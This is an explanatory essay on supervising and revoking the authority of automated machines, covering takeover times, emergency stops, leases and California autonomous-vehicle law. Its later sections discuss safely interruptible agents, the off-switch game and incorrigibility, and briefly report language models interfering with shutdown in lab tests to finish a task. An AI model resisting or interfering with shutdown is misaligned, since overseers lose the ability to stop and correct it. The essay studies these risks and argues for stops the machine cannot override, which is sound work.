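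Sarter and Woods define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Anticipation matters because advanced systems also change modes by themselves, for instance on reaching a target altitude, and the same pilot action can have different effects at different times. In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. By Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Within that range, the selection also activated open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash because the engines were idling.

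The display can also be ambiguous. On one airliner, pilots used the same window to enter either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and the two numbers looked almost alike. At 140 knots, a descent of 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet per minute. A pilot who enters that angle while the window is set to vertical speed may descend at 2,500 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate.

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible technology demands more knowledge and attention from operators. Manufacturers often add modes because different customers want different features, so reducing them has a commercial cost. Training can help if pilots practise the awkward transitions instead of just memorising facts about them. In the simulator, 15% of the pilots failed to apply their knowledge of the autothrottle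 when they needed it, although they could explain its behaviour afterwards.

### Seeing, predicting and redirecting

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) addresses these problems with a method for building robots that work closely with people. The method has three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. The operator must be able to see the relevant parts of the machine's state, predict its actions well enough to rely on them, and change what it does. The requirements apply in both directions, so the robot must also be able to observe and anticipate its operator.

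Designers begin with a table that lists each step in a task, who can perform it and who could help. Suppose the inspection drone sometimes mistakes a rust stain for a leak and the operator can usually tell the difference. To correct the drone, the operator needs to see the picture, know when the drone will ask for help, and be able to change its route by answering.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second, which made it impractical for a person to help the robot balance, so Johnson's team concentrated on making its walking software reliable. But the operator could recognise a hose far more reliably than the robot.

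Before the robot moved its arm, the operator could drag a virtual arm into position on the screen. The virtual arm turned green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not. In the five hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The operator controlled individual joints for the remaining 1%, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

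The team first tried to automate grasping the hose with a fixed sequence of movements. It often failed, because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a good grip and the operator had no chance to check. The team then made the sequence pause and show its next movement, but the operator could still only watch or abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the contest, 8 of 50 such sequences failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all 8.

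The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in their walking software, their operators and how much they had practised. The eight recoveries are more informative because they show what the operator used the extra control for, although nobody ran the same tasks without it.

The green and red arm showed what the robot was able to do, but a display of authority would have to show what the machine is allowed to do. On the drone operator's screen, one line could mark how far the drone can fly on its battery and another, usually much closer, how far its grant allows it to go. If the crane's exclusion zone moves and the planned route is no longer allowed, the display should also show this before the drone turns away from the route.

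Experiments suggest that such displays can help. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles with advice from a software agent. For each mission, the agent ranked two plans, and its first choice was wrong three times out of eight because it lacked information the operator had. When the display also showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, participants were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, without reporting a higher workload. A review of transparency research by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir also found promising effects on performance and on operators' understanding of the situation.

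Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who were shown an estimate of the car's ability to keep driving took over faster when necessary than those who weren't, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is sensible if the estimate is reliable. If it is too high, however, these drivers are less prepared to take over than drivers who distrust it and keep watching.

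### The time condition

An operator who understands the machine perfectly may still be too late. Let *T* be the time from the first usable warning to the last moment at which the operator can prevent harm. They can take over in time only if

*T* > *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act).

The Norwegian researcher Ørnulf Rødseth and his colleagues use two quantities to apply the same idea to ships. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the ship is guaranteed to manage without help. The maximum response time is the longest the operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and act. The ship may run without constant supervision only while the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time. If the deadline is 30 minutes on the open sea, the officer could be in another room. In a harbour approach it might be only one minute, so the officer would have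 to be at the controls.

This version demands a lot of the machine, which must predict how long it can continue safely. If a ship predicts 30 minutes of safe operation and then meets an unlit fishing boat it can't handle, the prediction was wrong, however alert the officer is. This version also uses the operator's maximum response time, whereas most experiments report averages.

### How quickly drivers take over

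In automated driving, takeover time is the interval between a warning, or a visible hazard, and the driver's first intervention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

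Comparisons within the same study show which conditions made a difference.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
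| More time available | 1.35 s slower |

Drivers holding a device need an extra 1.33 seconds to take over, during which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 48 metres. Using a screen built into the dashboard adds much less delay, which supports letting drivers use the car's own display but not their phones. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so takeover times reflect when drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and many of those drivers could presumably have acted sooner. But participants in these experiments generally know that the car will ask them to take over. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months may respond more slowly than a participant about to take over for the second time in an hour. Only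 five of the 129 studies used a real car.

The averages also hide the people most at risk. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two authors of the meta-analysis, warn that individual times could be much longer and that collisions come from the outliers. One group of older drivers, who were reading when the warning came, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 8% would need more than 7 seconds and about 1.2% more than 10. (Their situation was not urgent, so they might have hurried in a real emergency.)

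Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that the car should allow the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They count a takeover from the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. A driver can do either before working out which lane is free, so the first movement doesn't show that they have understood the situation.

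Liang and colleagues compared 11 studies in which researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. They subtracted the average takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, and got an average buffer of 6 seconds. The buffer is a rough guide at best, because the recommendations depend on which times the researchers chose to test. In eight of the studies, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the researchers might well have recommended 20 seconds if they had tested it.

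A takeover request can also come too early, because drivers who can't yet see anything wrong may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to adapt the warning to the driver, using cameras that track the driver's gaze and sensors on the wheel and pedals. The proposal is plausible but mostly untested. It also can't give the driver more warning than the car has, unless the car slows down.

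### Ten seconds at 130 kilometres per hour

UN Regulation 157 requires that drivers have time to take over from automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver does something else. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour. In January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand, which intensifies after at most 4 seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre normally starts no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began, but it may start earlier if the car or the system has a severe fault.

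At 130 kilometres per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop, for a total of 524 metres. A car's sensors can't reliably recognise a hazard that far ahead, particularly round a bend or over the crest of a hill.

The 10 seconds are therefore useful mainly when the car knows about the problem in advance or can keep driving despite it. It can find the end of the motorway on a map, and rain that gradually gets heavier gives it some warning. If a stationary lorry appears 120 metres ahead, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without relying on the driver.

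This makes the regulation much more realistic than a design that sounds an alarm and gives up control. The operator in Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before the crash. If 1.2% of drivers need more than 10 seconds, as in the calculation for older drivers, 12 of every 1,000 transition demands will end with the car starting to stop on the motorway, which is much better than leaving nobody in control.

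The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver is available, using signs such as eye movements, changes of posture and use of the controls. These checks detect a sleeping driver before a takeover is needed, but they can't establish whether a driver who is awake understands the traffic. The UN forum that wrote Regulation 157 has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, which depend more on the manufacturer's safety case than on requirements for one function.

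### Does more automation make failures worse?

The usual worry about automation is that it takes away the practice and attention people need when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to test this. As the degree of automation increased, people performed better while it worked but worse when it failed, and they were less aware of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The drone's operator still has a decision to make if the software only marks possible leaks on a picture, but mostly watches if it also picks the route.

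The trade-off doesn't mean that less automation is safer overall. Let *f* be the chance that the automation fails on a given occasion, *g* the benefit when it works and *L* the additional harm when it fails. More automation is worthwhile if

(1 − *f*)*g* > *fL*.

If the software fails on one in 1,000 occasions, the additional harm from a failure would have to be at least 999 times the benefit on an ordinary occasion to outweigh the total benefit. But the harm from each failure may grow as failures become rarer, because an operator who deals with a failure once a year gets less practice than one who deals with it every week. Making the software ten times as reliable may therefore reduce the total harm from failures by less than a factor of ten.

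Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They did not find the predicted trade-off when licensed operators ran a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. One possible reason is that trained crews worked together on a process that usually changes slowly, whereas many laboratory experiments give one volunteer a sudden failure. The two results are compatible if the trade-off is strongest for people who work alone with little training and little time, as drivers of automated cars do more often than control-room crews.

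### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight compared with other evidence. It leads operators to make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, even though their gauges showed everything they needed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. In a separate simulator study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. All of them shut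 the engine down, though they said in interviews that a warning like that would not be enough reason to do so.

When researchers compared pairs of people with individuals, the pairs were no better at noticing what the computer had missed. Two people who each miss 41% of events independently would both miss only 17% of them, but the people in each pair may not have worked independently. Each may have relied on the other as well as on the computer, or both may have relied on the computer in the same way.

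Reliable machines make complacency worse, because an operator who has seen hundreds of correct decisions has little reason to check the next one. Operators detect failures better when a machine's reliability varies than when it stays constant, and experience alone doesn't cure complacency. To keep operators alert without making the machine less reliable, a supervisor can insert harmless test cases. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. In some experiments, telling people that they would have to account for their decisions also reduced automation bias.

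At the chemical plant, the shift manager could ask the operator to check each picture for a leak before seeing the software's answer. This keeps the operator's opinion independent but takes extra time on every picture, so she might reserve it for the few where a mistake would be serious.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, *I*, is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work alone again. While one robot has the operator's attention, *N*/*I* others can be working, so the total is

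*N*/*I* + 1.

If a drone can fly for 5 minutes alone and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can manage six drones.

The estimate leaves out the time a drone may spend waiting while the operator helps another drone, works out what is happening on a new screen, or fails to notice that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to a simulation of several independent drones. The predicted number that one person could control dropped by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated system where the operator only dealt with exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

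Fan-out also describes average workload, whereas takeovers depend on what happens when two machines need help together. Suppose each of the six drones has one emergency an hour, at random, and each emergency occupies the operator for 2 minutes. When one drone calls for help, the chance that the operator is already busy with at least one of the other five is about

1 − (58/60)^5 ≈ 0.16.

With 12 drones it is about 31%. This may not matter if a call can wait 2 minutes. But if the operator has to respond within 10 seconds, one person can't be a dependable safeguard for even six drones, although fan-out suggests that six is manageable.

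This is why we can't conclude much from the ratio of machines to people alone. One remote agent for every 43 Waymo cars would be far too few if agents had to prevent collisions, but the cars are supposed to do that themselves and request help with things that can wait. In Parasuraman and colleagues' game with simulated robots, flexible control helped with four robots but not with eight, which also suggests that a screen can show many more robots than an operator has attention to spare for.

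### Real and nominal supervision

Supervision is a safeguard only if the supervisor could change the outcome. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, notes that human intervention gives little protection when problems come to light too late or when operators lack information, time or authority. A person may have all three for one function of a machine and none for another. For the inspection drone, they might look like this. (The figures are invented, apart from the drone's speed and braking.)

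| Situation | Time before it is too late | What the operator has | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone hovers and asks whether a stain is a leak | 5 minutes | A clear picture and a way to answer | Real |
| A cable comes into view 10 metres ahead | 0.75 seconds | A clear picture, but no time to react | Nominal |
| The altimeter sticks and the drone slowly descends | 2 minutes | A screen that shows only the false altitude | Nominal |
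| The return route now passes under the crane | 1 minute | A clear map, but no permission to change the route | Nominal unless the shift manager answers |

The operator has so little time to react to the cable because the drone flies at 5 metres per second and needs 6.25 of the 10 metres to stop. It covers the other 3.75 metres in 0.75 seconds, far less than most people need. Slowing to 1 metre per second cuts the stopping distance to 0.25 metres and gives the operator 9.75 seconds, 13 times as long. If that is too slow for the shift manager, the software has to avoid cables without help, and the safety case should not count the operator as protection against them.

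The other two problems need different solutions. A second altitude reading or a picture of the ground would let the operator see that the drone is sinking. For the crane, the shift manager could let the operator stop the drone at any point on its way home, even if only the manager may approve a new route.

She can hold unannounced drills to check whether operators would take over in time. The software could show a false altitude while a backup controller keeps the drone safe, and record whether the operator intervenes before the deadline. Even if operators pass 60 drills in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on their failure rate is still about 5%, by the rule of three. The drills also have to come at inconvenient times, such as near the end of a night shift or while another drone needs attention, because an operator who expects a test will be watching the altimeter.

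## How is a machine's authority revoked?

An operator who notices that a sinking drone's altimeter has stuck still has to choose how to take authority back. Steering the drone upward by hand would work, but ordering it to hover would not, because it uses the same altimeter to hold its height and would keep sinking.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant, in whole or in part, before the machine has finished its task. It can take five forms.

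| Form | What happens to the drone | What it may still do | How its authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The operator tells it to hover | Hold its position; land if the battery runs low | The operator tells it to continue |
| Narrow | The shift manager closes the north side of the plant | Everything else in the grant | She reopens the north side |
| Take over | The operator steers by hand | Keep itself stable | The operator hands control back |
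| Stop | Somebody presses the emergency stop | Land | Somebody inspects the drone and resets the stop |
| Withdraw permanently | The shift manager cancels the grant | Nothing | She writes a new grant |

The last column matters to anyone who goes near the machine. A paused drone on a roof can take off as soon as the operator tells it to continue, so a technician who wants to clean its lens should ask for a stop.

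Public authorities use some of the same forms of revocation on companies. California's DMV can narrow, suspend or revoke a robotaxi company's permit. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, and a company that asks within ten days gets a hearing before the order takes effect. The DMV can also act at once, for instance if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can then have a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the affected cars stay off the road in the meantime. Under an earlier version of these rules, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

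### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The definitions here follow those given by Schneider Electric, an industrial equipment maker.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | The drone's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Off | It falls |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, which then goes off | Off | It lands and switches off its motors |
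| 2 | The machine brakes under power | On | It hovers |

A category 0 stop is the simplest and depends on the fewest things working, but it doesn't control how the machine stops. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path. An arm reaching around a person might swing into them. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stops. Machines with heavy moving parts may also keep turning after the power goes off, and Schneider Electric warns users to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped.

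Cutting power is even worse when the machine needs power to stay safe. If the inspection drone loses motor power at a height of 20 metres while flying at 5 metres per second, it hits the ground about two seconds later and 10 metres further on, at roughly 20 metres per second. An electromagnetic crane that loses power drops its load.

Category 1 also has a weakness, because it relies on the controller to brake the machine, and the controller may be the part that has failed. wenglor's *Stop Category* describes a version that cuts the power after a time delay. With a half-second delay, a failed controller can push an arm moving at 1 metre per second another half metre before the power goes off. The delay should therefore be just long enough for a normal stop.

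### The emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

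The standard also requires a design that lets people decide to press the button without thinking about the consequences. The designer has to think about them instead, and a mobile machine has many to consider. The drone's button should cut the motors if the drone is on the pad and make it land if it is in the air, but the designer also has to decide what happens if it is above a tank of acid. Hovering would not be enough, because wenglor says a category 2 stop may not be used in the event of danger. Such a stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again.

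By default, each emergency stop button stops the whole machine, but the ISO standard allows a button to cover a smaller zone if stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards. For instance, a button that stops a leaking pump should probably not stop the fans that clear the gas. The standard doesn't apply to machines that an emergency stop would not make safer, such as an airliner in flight.

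### Commands and leases

A wired stop button beside a machine is almost always available, but a stop command sent by radio won't arrive if the link is down, and the operator may not know that it failed. Under a lease, a drone may fly only while it keeps receiving renewals. If they stop, its authority lapses and its fallback begins. Many trains use a similar principle, braking automatically if the driver releases a pedal or ignores a regular prompt.

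A lease limits how far the machine can go after the link fails. Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres per second holds a 5-second lease and loses its link just after a renewal. It flies up to 50 metres before the lease lapses and then needs 17.5 metres to stop, or 67.5 in all. For a speed *v*, a lease of length *L* and a stopping distance *D*, the limit is

*vL* + *D*.

If a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 17.5 metres to brake and has to stop within 40 metres, the lease on its authority can last at most (40 − 17.5)/10 = 2.25 seconds. A stop command that arrives after a quarter of a second would stop it within 20 metres, so the operator needs the command as well as the lease.

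Shorter leases cause more needless stops. Suppose the operator's station sends a renewal every second, the radio loses 1% of renewals at random, and a lease of *k* seconds lapses after *k* losses in a row.

| Lease | Furthest the drone can go after losing the link | Average flying time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 27.5 m | 100 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 37.5 m | 2.8 hours |
| 3 seconds | 47.5 m | 12 days |
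| 5 seconds | 67.5 m | 320 years |

Three seconds looks like a good choice on these figures, but real radio losses come in bursts. Any of these leases would lapse on every round when the drone passes behind the steel tower at the chemical plant. The shift manager could issue a longer lease for that stretch alone, but she would have to accept that nobody can recall the drone while it is behind the tower. She could also put a second antenna on the far side of the tower.

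If a server renews a drone's lease automatically, the renewals show that the server and the link work, but not that anybody is watching the drone. Asking the operator to press a key every three seconds would be too burdensome, and they would soon do it without looking. A sensible arrangement has a short lease that the server renews and a longer one, of perhaps ten minutes, that only the operator can renew. The European Union's rule that autonomous mobile machinery must not operate while its supervisory function is inactive has much the same effect as the short lease.

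### Revoking authority across a fleet

Suppose a manager sends a stop command to 500 drones and 1% of them are out of contact. Five drones keep flying, and unless drones acknowledge the command, she can't tell which five. Leases, which expire unless renewed, would stop those five, but if the server that renews them fails, all 500 drones stop at about the same time, wherever they are. A fleet of driverless cars that did this in traffic could cause a worse jam than the San Francisco blackout did. It is often better to withdraw a fleet's authority area by area, or to let each car finish its trip but not start another.

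California lets emergency officials revoke autonomous vehicles' authority to operate in a particular area. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) has allowed dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place by its address, intersection or coordinates. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

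The two-minute deadline applies to issuing the direction, and the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so a car half a mile from a fire could reach it before the manufacturer has to act. Cars already in the area have to drive out, possibly past hoses and fire engines. The California DMV says it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule, depending on the circumstances.

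Each message also sets how long the restriction lasts, and an official can extend it. This is the reverse of a lease, because the cars get their authority back if the official does nothing. Automatic expiry keeps forgotten restrictions from accumulating across a city, but cars may drive back into the street if a fire captain is too busy to send an extension.

For single cars, the same law requires that an emergency official be able to reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds, either on a dedicated telephone line or through a voice device in the car. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Heavy trucks need the telephone line but not the voice device. The 30-second limit again applies only to answering the official. The California DMV adopted matching regulations on 28 April 2026, and since 1 July it has required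 makers of lighter driverless vehicles to certify that they comply.

California will add to these duties on 1 July 2028, when the requirements of Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, take effect. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a manufacturer will have to acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes. The fire captain will then know that the company has the message, but not whether every car does. The manufacturer will also have to send local technicians, who can drive or tow a car away, as soon as it learns that a car is blocking traffic or an official wants help.

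Some of the new duties address failures of a whole fleet. Manufacturers must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of their cars, and must send technicians to cars they can't recover remotely. They also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at the same time. This capacity would help in another blackout only if the company also had enough agents.

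According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote staff for commercial driverless vehicles without manual controls must be able to do three things when an emergency official needs them to: put the vehicle in neutral so that the official can move it, make it move as directed, and turn it off so that it stays where it is until an official says otherwise. The third is close to the emergency stop in ISO 13850, with the official in charge of the reset.

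### Grants that have changed hands

Revocation takes longer when authority has passed through several software agents. Suppose the shift manager gives a scheduling agent a 5-second lease on the fast drone, the scheduling agent gives a survey agent a 5-second lease, and the survey agent does the same for the drone's controller. She then stops renewing. The scheduling agent's lease has up to 5 seconds left, and just before it lapses, the agent can renew the survey agent's lease for another 5. The survey agent can do the same for the controller. With *n* leases of length *L* in a chain, the drone can keep its authority for up to

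*nL*.

That delay is 15 seconds here, in which the drone flies 150 metres. If no lease may outlast the one above it, the delay falls back to *L*, or 5 seconds, in which the drone flies 50 metres.

Software agents often prove their authority with a token, a digital credential that the recipient can check without contacting the issuer. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, point out that such tokens are hard to revoke immediately, because a recipient that checks one offline can't detect that the issuer has cancelled it. Checking online solves this but makes the token unusable when the network is down. Short expiry times are a compromise, but they cause needless stops, as any other lease does.

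Bhatia and Neuman focus more on what happens to the person at the top of the chain. In their example, a personal assistant agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and asks the letting agency's agent to collect the application documents. That agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly ends the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person in the same position could have argued with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

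Their proposal adapts a method from database research, where programmers pair each step of a long transaction with another that undoes it. The token that permits a step would also carry the instructions and authority for undoing it, so that an agent at the far end of the chain has them when the permission ends. If a loss can't be undone, as with the deposit, the system should ask the user to choose before it aborts. This is a position paper about software and contains no experiments. It also warns that easy recovery may tempt developers to be less careful about avoiding mistakes, though nobody has measured this in systems of several agents.

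### Work left half done

Undoing a step is harder with physical work. For example, a shift manager might revoke a maintenance robot's authority when it has removed four of the eight bolts on a pipe joint. If the robot freezes, the joint may leak when the pressure rises. The grant of authority could require the robot to refit the bolts before it stops, or to hold still and call a fitter if it has already taken out the gasket.

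A robot that refits the bolts before stopping is still working on the pipe after its authority has been revoked. That is acceptable if the manager only wants it somewhere else, but if she revoked its authority because it was stripping the threads, it should not refit the bolts. She therefore needs two commands, "finish safely" and "stop now", and somebody has to know how to make the joint safe after the second. It would be better to isolate and drain the pipe before the robot starts, so that it can stop at any bolt without causing a leak.

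### Protecting the stop channel

Anyone who can send a false stop command can halt the machine. In August 2023, somebody in north-west Poland halted about 20 trains by transmitting the radio signal for an emergency stop. The signal was three unencrypted tones, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it. This openness also has a purpose, because it lets any railway worker with a radio stop a train.

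For a machine that is safe when stopped, a reasonable rule is to make stopping easy and restarting hard. The inspection drone could obey a stop from any handset on the site but accept renewals and restarts only with a digital signature from the operator's station. Each signed message also needs a number higher than the last, or an attacker could record a genuine renewal and replay it after the shift manager has revoked the grant. The rule suits aircraft and insulin pumps less well, because a false stop could injure someone.

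Leases defend against an attacker who blocks stop commands, but the same attacker can stop the drone by jamming the renewals. The drone can't distinguish jamming from a signal blocked by a steel tower, so the designer can only make sure the fallback is safe even if someone deliberately triggers it at the worst place on the route.

Emergency geofencing has a similar weakness. California's law allows officials to use "commonly available communication methods", which is practical in an emergency but could let an impostor send a false message. The manufacturer has two minutes to act on a message, including any time it spends checking who sent it. When an official gives notice of wanting to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, and the two could agree on passwords or a call-back number before any emergency. The California DMV also requires manufacturers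 to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands.

The machine's own controller is another risk. If the route-planning software can set the clock that times the lease, or renew the lease, a bug could keep the drone flying indefinitely. The clock and the lease check should be in the gate, where the planner can't change them.

### When interruptions change what a machine learns

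A machine that learns from experience may also learn from the operator's interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this for reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to higher numerical rewards. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them.

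Suppose the drone can survey the near side of the plant for a reward of 6 or fly to the far side, where completing the survey earns 10 and going home earns 0. The operator sends it home from the far side half the time, for reasons unrelated to the drone. Two standard learning rules then give different results.

- Sarsa values a step by the action that the drone actually takes next. The far side is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5, so the drone learns to stay on the near side.
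- Q-learning values a step by the best action available next, whether or not the drone takes it. The far side is worth 10, so the drone keeps going there.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't, although a small change to Sarsa makes it so. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation, and the operator to leave it alone often enough for it to learn what happens without interruptions.

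Those conditions are a serious obstacle for physical machines. A drone can't repeatedly try flying into a tower, and the theorem covers only what happens after unlimited experience. Ignoring interruptions isn't always the right aim either. If the operator keeps calling the drone back because the far side is full of cables, the interruptions contain exactly what the drone ought to learn. A safely interruptible drone would ignore that information and go back every time, until somebody changed its reward or its grant. A learner that takes no account of interruptions also has no incentive to protect the stop mechanism, even though it has none to resist being stopped, so it might choose a route that scrapes off its antenna.

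### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can act, do nothing, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine simply acts, the average result is

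0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the machine defers to someone who always judges correctly, that person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine does better by leaving the switch alone because the person's decision provides information it lacks.

Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. They allow the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so deferring yields

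8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. With a less reliable judge, acting alone has a better expected result, even though the machine's only goal is to get what the person wants.

A more confident machine has less reason to defer. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. But a machine with a faulty model of what people want may be both confident and wrong, which is when the off switch is needed most. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructs examples in which programming errors remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

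The game also assumes that switching the machine off does no harm and that waiting for the person causes no loss. In the example, a loss of more than 4 from waiting would make deferring worse than acting, even with a perfect judge. If stopping partway did as much damage as the bad action, the average with a perfect judge would fall back to 4, and deferring would gain nothing. Stopping a drone in mid-air or a robot that has removed half the bolts may do nearly that much damage, so a safe way to stop also makes deferring more valuable.

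Few machines in service meet the model's main assumption. An ordinary learning controller pursues the reward its programmers gave it and doesn't account for the possibility that they chose badly. In laboratory tests, some current language models have interfered with shutdown to finish a task. A designer should therefore not rely on a machine to leave its off switch working. If the drone's stop command goes straight to the gate, the drone will land even when its planner calculates a 99% chance that the operator is wrong.

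## Who is answerable for what a machine does within its limits?

A stop command helps only if somebody sees a reason to send it. Suppose the inspection drone hovers beside a scaffold to photograph a flange. Its downdraught lifts a loose sheet of plywood, which slides off the far side and breaks a fitter's arm. The drone stays within its authorised limits throughout, and the fitter is standing a few metres to one side of the flight path.

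Three people might have prevented the injury, though none of them chose where the drone would hover. The manufacturer's test engineer knew that the drone could lift loose sheets from 4 metres away, but left this out of the manual. The shift manager knew about the scaffold but not about the downdraught. The operator saw the sheet start to move one second before it fell.

### How the problem arises

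Four plausible claims about the accident conflict with one another.

1. People should answer only for what they had the authority to decide.
2. When people delegate a decision, the machine makes it.
3. A machine can't answer for anything. It has no money to pay compensation, and punishing it would achieve nothing.
4. Somebody should answer when a machine injures a person.

If the drone alone decided where to hover, the first three claims imply that nobody is answerable for the broken arm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines whose makers can't fully predict their behavior because the machines learn.

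Part of the conflict comes from the word "answer", which can mean paying compensation, accepting blame or facing prosecution. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer didn't choose the act. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of civil liability require only a simple causal link, whereas criminal law usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The plant or its insurer could therefore pay the fitter without anyone settling who chose the hovering position, but blame and punishment are harder to assign.

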